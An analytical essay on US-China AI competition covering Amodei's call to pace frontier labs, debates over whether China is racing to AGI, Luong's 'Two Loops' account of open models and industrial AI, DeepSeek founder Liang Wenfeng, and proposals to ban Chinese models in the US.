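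Amodei now wants American labs to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

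In the same essay, he still warned that America and everyone else would be in serious danger if China took the lead in AI (Associated Press, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026). He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

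The two demands belong together because American labs that paused for a year would lose an eight-month lead but keep part of a two-year one. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Amodei expected his measures to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

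An industry commentator told that newspaper that Amodei was protecting his business. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain if they fell behind. But Amodei was also asking for limits on his own company, which is harder to explain by commercial motives alone.

Donald Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same fear of China, calling efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still held that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

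### AI for the whole economy

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025, Kristy Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argue that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and that its top leaders have never made AGI a national target. Beijing wants AI to raise productivity and move the economy away from cheap exports. It has plans to spread AI through industry but has shown no sign of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

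ChinaTalk had tested the same question some months earlier with an imaginary debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic mostly followed the money:

- A ministry that listed general AI among its priorities asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The same funding round covered the metaverse.
- The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. This had to pay for robots, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as models. Stargate, an American data-centre project, planned to spend $100 billion a year.
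- China had added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024, but had scattered them among small clusters, many of them underused.

The Believer answered that China would build large clusters if export controls didn't prevent it. The Skeptic's third point is the best reply, because a government in a hurry would have gathered the chips it already had. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy.

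The strongest objection comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which agrees that China is spreading AI through its society but denies that it has de-emphasised AGI. CSET's paper *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes leading state-funded institutes that are looking for routes to AGI other than large language models, including AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Anyone who measures China's ambition by the size of its language models would miss this work.

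It is a good reason to doubt that Beijing has no interest in AGI, but weak evidence of a race. Governments fund much long-term research without expecting to get results before a rival. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote only that China was not "presently" racing, which is compatible with long-term work on AGI.

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China is weak at spreading new technology through its economy, and points to its limited use of earlier information technologies. Beijing may want AI used everywhere and fail to achieve it. Microsoft's estimates for late 2025 are consistent with Ding's argument. They show 16.3% of people using AI in China and 28.3% in the United States, although Microsoft had less complete data for China. These figures don't contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, whose claim is about what Beijing wants.

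#### What happened next

ChinaTalk said it would change its mind if the government or large investors pooled resources on a huge scale while talking about AGI in a new way. Neither has clearly happened. The national AI fund made only a small investment in DeepSeek, and Huawei's chips are spread among several competing companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's one clear forecast was that official support for open source was unlikely to fade soon. Xi Jinping praised openness in July 2026, though Graham Webster warns against treating the speech as a firm commitment. The commerce ministry's draft export controls in October put some limits on that support without ending it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also saw strong Chinese interest in cooperating on AI risks. The hotline suggests they were right, but it is a modest step.

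### Companies and governments

The title of the Wire China essay says that China isn't racing to AGI but American companies are. This compares a government with a group of companies, when a fair comparison would be between the two governments or between the two countries' labs. Washington had no Manhattan Project for AGI in September 2025 either, and several Chinese companies did say they wanted to build AGI.

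The Chinese labs have similar aims to the American ones. ChinaTalk's Believer quoted Liang as saying "Our destination is AGI," Yang Zhilin as calling AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Yan Junjie as comparing the road to AGI to the Long March. Eddie Wu said AGI was Alibaba's ultimate goal.

Chinese labs resemble American ones much less in resources. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) lists the largest training runs of 2025, with 5 × 10²⁶ calculations for xAI's Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which makes the American run about 33 times as large. The labs may still be in a race, but that word suggests a closer contest than these figures show.

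Neither government's aims exactly match its labs' ambitions. Beijing has mostly talked about industry, while American officials adopted the language of a race earlier. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It also notes that technology companies that promoted the competition with China won large defence contracts.

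So it is consistent to believe that Liang is trying to build AGI and that Xi is trying to modernise factories. It is harder to say whether this difference matters for American policy. Amodei would say it matters little, because Beijing could take over whatever the labs build. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke would consider it very important, because a government that isn't in a hurry has more reason to agree to common safety rules. *China is running multiple AI races*, from the American think tank Brookings, suggests in its title a way to resolve the disagreement.

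### "Two Loops": openness as industrial strategy

Ngor Luong wrote *Two Loops* in March 2026 for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Her paper explains how China could gain from AI even if its best models stay behind America's. It describes two cycles that reinforce each other.

In **the digital loop**, a lab publishes a model, developers adapt it, and other labs learn from the results and build on them. ByteDance, for example, trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to describe videos, and in late 2025 the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face. DeepSeek used another Qwen model as the base for one of its small reasoning models.

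**The physical loop** uses data from the real economy. When a factory inspects its products with AI, its cameras record new examples of good and faulty parts. Engineers train the model on these examples, so it makes fewer mistakes and the factory can give it harder work, which produces more data. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong that reduced equipment repairs by 20% this way and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year.

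**Small models** connect the loops. A factory needs a model that can spot a scratch, answer at once and run on a cheap computer beside the production line, even if the model can't prove theorems. The factory can start with an open model and adapt it in days rather than months. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who found that small models can do most of the routine work in AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost.

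American export controls restrict the chips that labs use to train large models, but they do little to stop a factory from adapting a small model. Luong therefore warns that Washington may be defending the wrong part of the industry.

#### Where does the factory's data go?

The physical loop does not automatically bring data back to the lab. When a factory trains Qwen on pictures of its own products, the factory's copy improves, but Alibaba's does not, because Alibaba never sees the pictures unless the factory shares them. A factory has good reason to keep them from competitors. A thousand factories could therefore improve their own copies without improving any Chinese lab's next model.

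A German or American factory can also download the same open-weight Qwen model and start its own loop. China's advantage would then come from having more factories, which it already had before any lab published a model.

Luong has a partial answer. Beijing has tried to make data move between companies by creating a National Data Administration in 2023, setting up a national register of public data and letting companies list data as an asset on their balance sheets. Two Chinese robot makers, AgiBot and Fourier, have published training data. But Tang Jie of Zhipu complained in April 2025 that China's good data was still "fragmented and scattered", and Luong reports that strict privacy law limits what apps such as WeChat can share.

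#### Was it ever a plan?

Luong's first finding is that China "has opted to go all in on an open-source approach". She can point to a long record of official interest in open source. In the early 2000s the government funded Red Flag Linux, meant to replace Microsoft Windows, and the 2017 AI plan encouraged open platforms. But the labs began publishing their models before Beijing paid them much attention, and some still keep their best ones closed. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or was forced into it by a shortage of chips.

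Her argument doesn't depend on a plan, because two loops can strengthen each other even if nobody designed them. Intention matters more for predicting whether China will stay open, because a company will change course as soon as openness stops benefiting it.

#### How the two loops have fared

The digital loop kept growing. Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, and by August 2026 Alibaba claimed over 300,000. Other parts of her account soon became outdated. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index at a quarter of the price per token. By December the best Chinese models had fallen well behind on the index and were no longer reliably cheaper to use. Luong also praised the labs' permissive licences, but Moonshot and Alibaba tightened theirs in summer 2026.

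There is still little evidence for the physical loop. One factory that saves $140,000 a year shows that the method works, but not that it gives China a national advantage. Stronger evidence would be a Chinese lab whose general model had improved because of factory data, or Chinese robots that had pulled ahead of foreign ones using the same open models.

Ngai and Leung (2026) make a similar argument for business readers in *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, but put more weight on weak demand at home. Chinese companies often build their own software instead of buying it, and the country's software market is about a quarter the size of America's. They argue that labs publish models partly to attract foreign users, and that some later sell those users a better closed model. This explanation fits Alibaba in 2026 better than a national strategy does.

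### Liang Wenfeng and Demis Hassabis

ChinaTalk thinks Liang was sincere in the leaked investor talk of May 2026 and has a highly personal view of the world. Other Chinese executives watch the market and the political mood, but on this reading Liang thinks machine intelligence is the only problem worth solving now. ChinaTalk's main evidence is how much of his own wealth he has put into DeepSeek.

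Liang Wenfeng's investment in DeepSeek is not conclusive evidence that he cares about more than profit, because the company is now so valuable that someone who cared only about profit might have made the same investment. His licensing of DeepSeek's models is better evidence, since he has passed up the fees that Moonshot asks of large cloud companies.

ChinaTalk compares Liang with Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the British lab DeepMind and sold it to Google. Both men wanted to research general intelligence and had little interest in products. According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine*, Google's Larry Page told Hassabis he could spend the best years of his life raising the money he needed or use Google's and start at once, and Hassabis chose Google.

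He later complained that he had become just another employee to Google and no longer had the deciding vote on what DeepMind produced. On 5 August 2026 he resigned from Google to work on drug discovery and study the effects of AGI on society.

Liang avoided that bargain by funding the early research from his hedge fund and keeping voting control when he took outside money. The comparison helps explain why he accepted investors so late and on such strict terms, whether or not he had Hassabis in mind.

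The comparison between Liang and Hassabis fails in two ways. Hassabis had to deal with the politics of one company, while Liang runs a firm that both governments treat as a symbol of national competition, and no share structure protects him from that. The two men also disagree about who should hold powerful AI. Mallaby describes Hassabis as convinced that it should stay with the people who understand it best, but Liang makes it available to anyone with enough hardware to run it.

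The strongest objection to this approach is that a founder's beliefs may not matter much. Chips, customers and officials limit what Liang can do, and ChinaTalk admits that his plans "might not be up to" DeepSeek. The reply is that labs still have choices within those limits. Moonshot and DeepSeek face the same government and chip controls, but they charge very different prices and use very different licences.

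Some of DeepSeek's staff seem to share the founder's convictions. Liu Shengyu, who writes the low-level code that runs models on chips, published a blog post on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu imagines one future in which AI makes everyone better off, and another, which he names after the video game Cyberpunk 2077, in which a few companies own the best AI and everyone else has only weak versions. He wants the best models to be open and cheap because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share theirs.

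Liu also expects AI to match his own skill within a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the same systems without him, and he calls this competition between companies, rather than countries, a "cruel arms race". His post suggests that American warnings about China can strengthen the targeted labs' commitment to open weights.

### Three tests from 2026

| What happened | Race to AGI | Practical AI | Industrial strategy | Founders as believers |
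|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several labs kept AGI as their goal | Fits the labs | No test, because it is about the government | No clear test | Fits |
| Open releases continued, with tighter licences and some closed flagships | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits in part | Fits DeepSeek best |
| Three labs announced safety measures | Fits poorly | Fits | No clear test | Not expected |

Open releases fit poorly with the view that the labs are in a race whose winner will stay ahead permanently. A lab that publishes its best model gives its methods to every rival, including the American ones. Amodei predicted in January 2025 that American labs would soon adopt DeepSeek's efficiency improvements. A lab that is behind may still publish to win users and recruits, so openness doesn't rule out a race, but it suggests that the labs don't expect one model to decide the outcome.

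The safety measures of late 2026 are only weak evidence against the view that Chinese labs are racing regardless of the risks. The labs gave up little, and a lab can delay a model briefly and still compete, as American labs that also talk of a race have done.

DeepSeek's December policy requires a documented safety margin before anyone outside the company can download its strongest models. ChinaTalk would have expected this result least, because it had suspected that Liang worried less than others about the dangers of AGI and that he assumed AGI would be open. Either Liang's views were more cautious than his talk to investors suggested, or other pressures influenced him.

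### Mistakes that keep coming back

#### One founder as the voice of a country

In February 2025 Wanning Sun, a media scholar in Sydney, drew on two interviews with Liang for *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* (Sun, 2025). She described him as an idealist who wanted Chinese companies to stop imitating American ones, and suggested that a new generation of Chinese researchers might surpass Western AI. Two interviews with one unusual man are weak evidence about a generation. A year later Yao Shunyu of Tencent said China's biggest shortage might be of people willing to bet on new ideas.

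Sun also dated both interviews to 2023, but Waves published the second, with its remarks about imitation and originality, in July 2024. The error hides how Liang's reasons changed between the two.

Other Chinese executives disagreed with Liang at the time. Robin Li, who runs Baidu, said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. An analyst who quoted Li instead of Liang could have argued that China had no interest in AGI.

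#### State and company as one actor

Amodei's January 2025 essay distinguished DeepSeek's researchers from the Chinese government. Anthropic's later paper on 2028 uses the phrase "the CCP's AI efforts" (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party) to describe models built mostly by private labs. That phrase skips a step in the argument, because Beijing can pressure these companies but did not found DeepSeek or tell it what to research.

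The labs are not independent of the government either. Beijing can intervene whenever it cares enough, as its new export registration rules show. Interconnects quotes Doug Guthrie, who advised Apple on China, as saying that nobody does business there without doing "exactly what the Chinese government wants you to do". Guthrie exaggerates, since ByteDance has kept its models closed while officials praise openness.

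#### A translated phrase as policy

In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for developing 通用人工智能. English versions usually translate this as "artificial general intelligence", so China's leaders appeared to have joined the race to build it. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which handles many tasks without matching human intelligence.

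The context suggests that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI rather than human-level intelligence. A few months later, the People's Daily explained the phrase by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI, and said general-purpose AI was at an early stage. Luong uses a separate abbreviation, GAI, to distinguish the two meanings. But when Liang or Yang uses the same Chinese words, he often means human-level intelligence. Translators have to choose a meaning each time, so the results of searching translated official documents for "AGI" depend on their choices.

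### Should America ban Chinese models?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 and set off a public quarrel in Silicon Valley. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, describes growing concern in Washington as foreign companies adopted Chinese models. The administration had already threatened Chinese labs with sanctions over distillation. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Anthropic had called for tighter export controls earlier in July, saying unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap.

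American supporters of open models blamed Anthropic for turning the government against them. Amodei replied that he objected to selling chips to China, not to open models (*Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models*, 2026). This is consistent with his 2025 argument, which is about who can train the most powerful AI. An American start-up that runs Kimi on American servers gives China no chips. It may give Moonshot money and influence, but those concerns are more about trade than about a race to AGI.

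*Two Loops* offers better arguments for restrictions. Luong warns that American companies could come to depend on models with built-in censorship and possible security flaws, and cites a finding by NIST, the government's standards institute, that DeepSeek's models were easier to attack than comparable American ones. She suggests that Congress consider common technical standards, transparency rules for models on American platforms and more support for using AI in industry, but she does not ask for a ban. Someone who accepts her account might also conclude that America needs better open models of its own, since developers choose Chinese ones largely because they are good and cheap.

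One claim about start-ups' use of Chinese models has become broader as people repeated it. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said there was an 80% chance that "they" were using a Chinese open model. Interconnects applies the remark to companies in his firm's portfolio, while Luong's paper presents it as a rough estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Casado was guessing about the companies he sees, and many start-ups pay for closed models instead. Anyone who cites the broader claim to show how dangerous the dependence is, or how costly a ban would be, is relying on a figure Casado did not give.

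The effect of a ban would depend on its form. In October the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek in federal civilian purchasing, which leaves private companies free to use it. A ban on Chinese APIs would keep Americans' data off Chinese servers and would be fairly easy to enforce. A ban on the weights would be much harder to enforce, because anyone who has downloaded them can copy them, rename them or train a new model from them. Interconnects argued in 2025 that America had neither the tools nor the culture to keep digital goods like these out.

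Sanctions could stop American cloud companies from making the payments to Moonshot that K3's licence requires of large sellers. That would cut the lab's income without removing existing copies of the model, and it would weaken the commercial case for publishing the next one. Moonshot might then stop publishing its models if it does so mainly to find paying partners, but sanctions on DeepSeek would probably not change Liang's mind if he publishes out of conviction.
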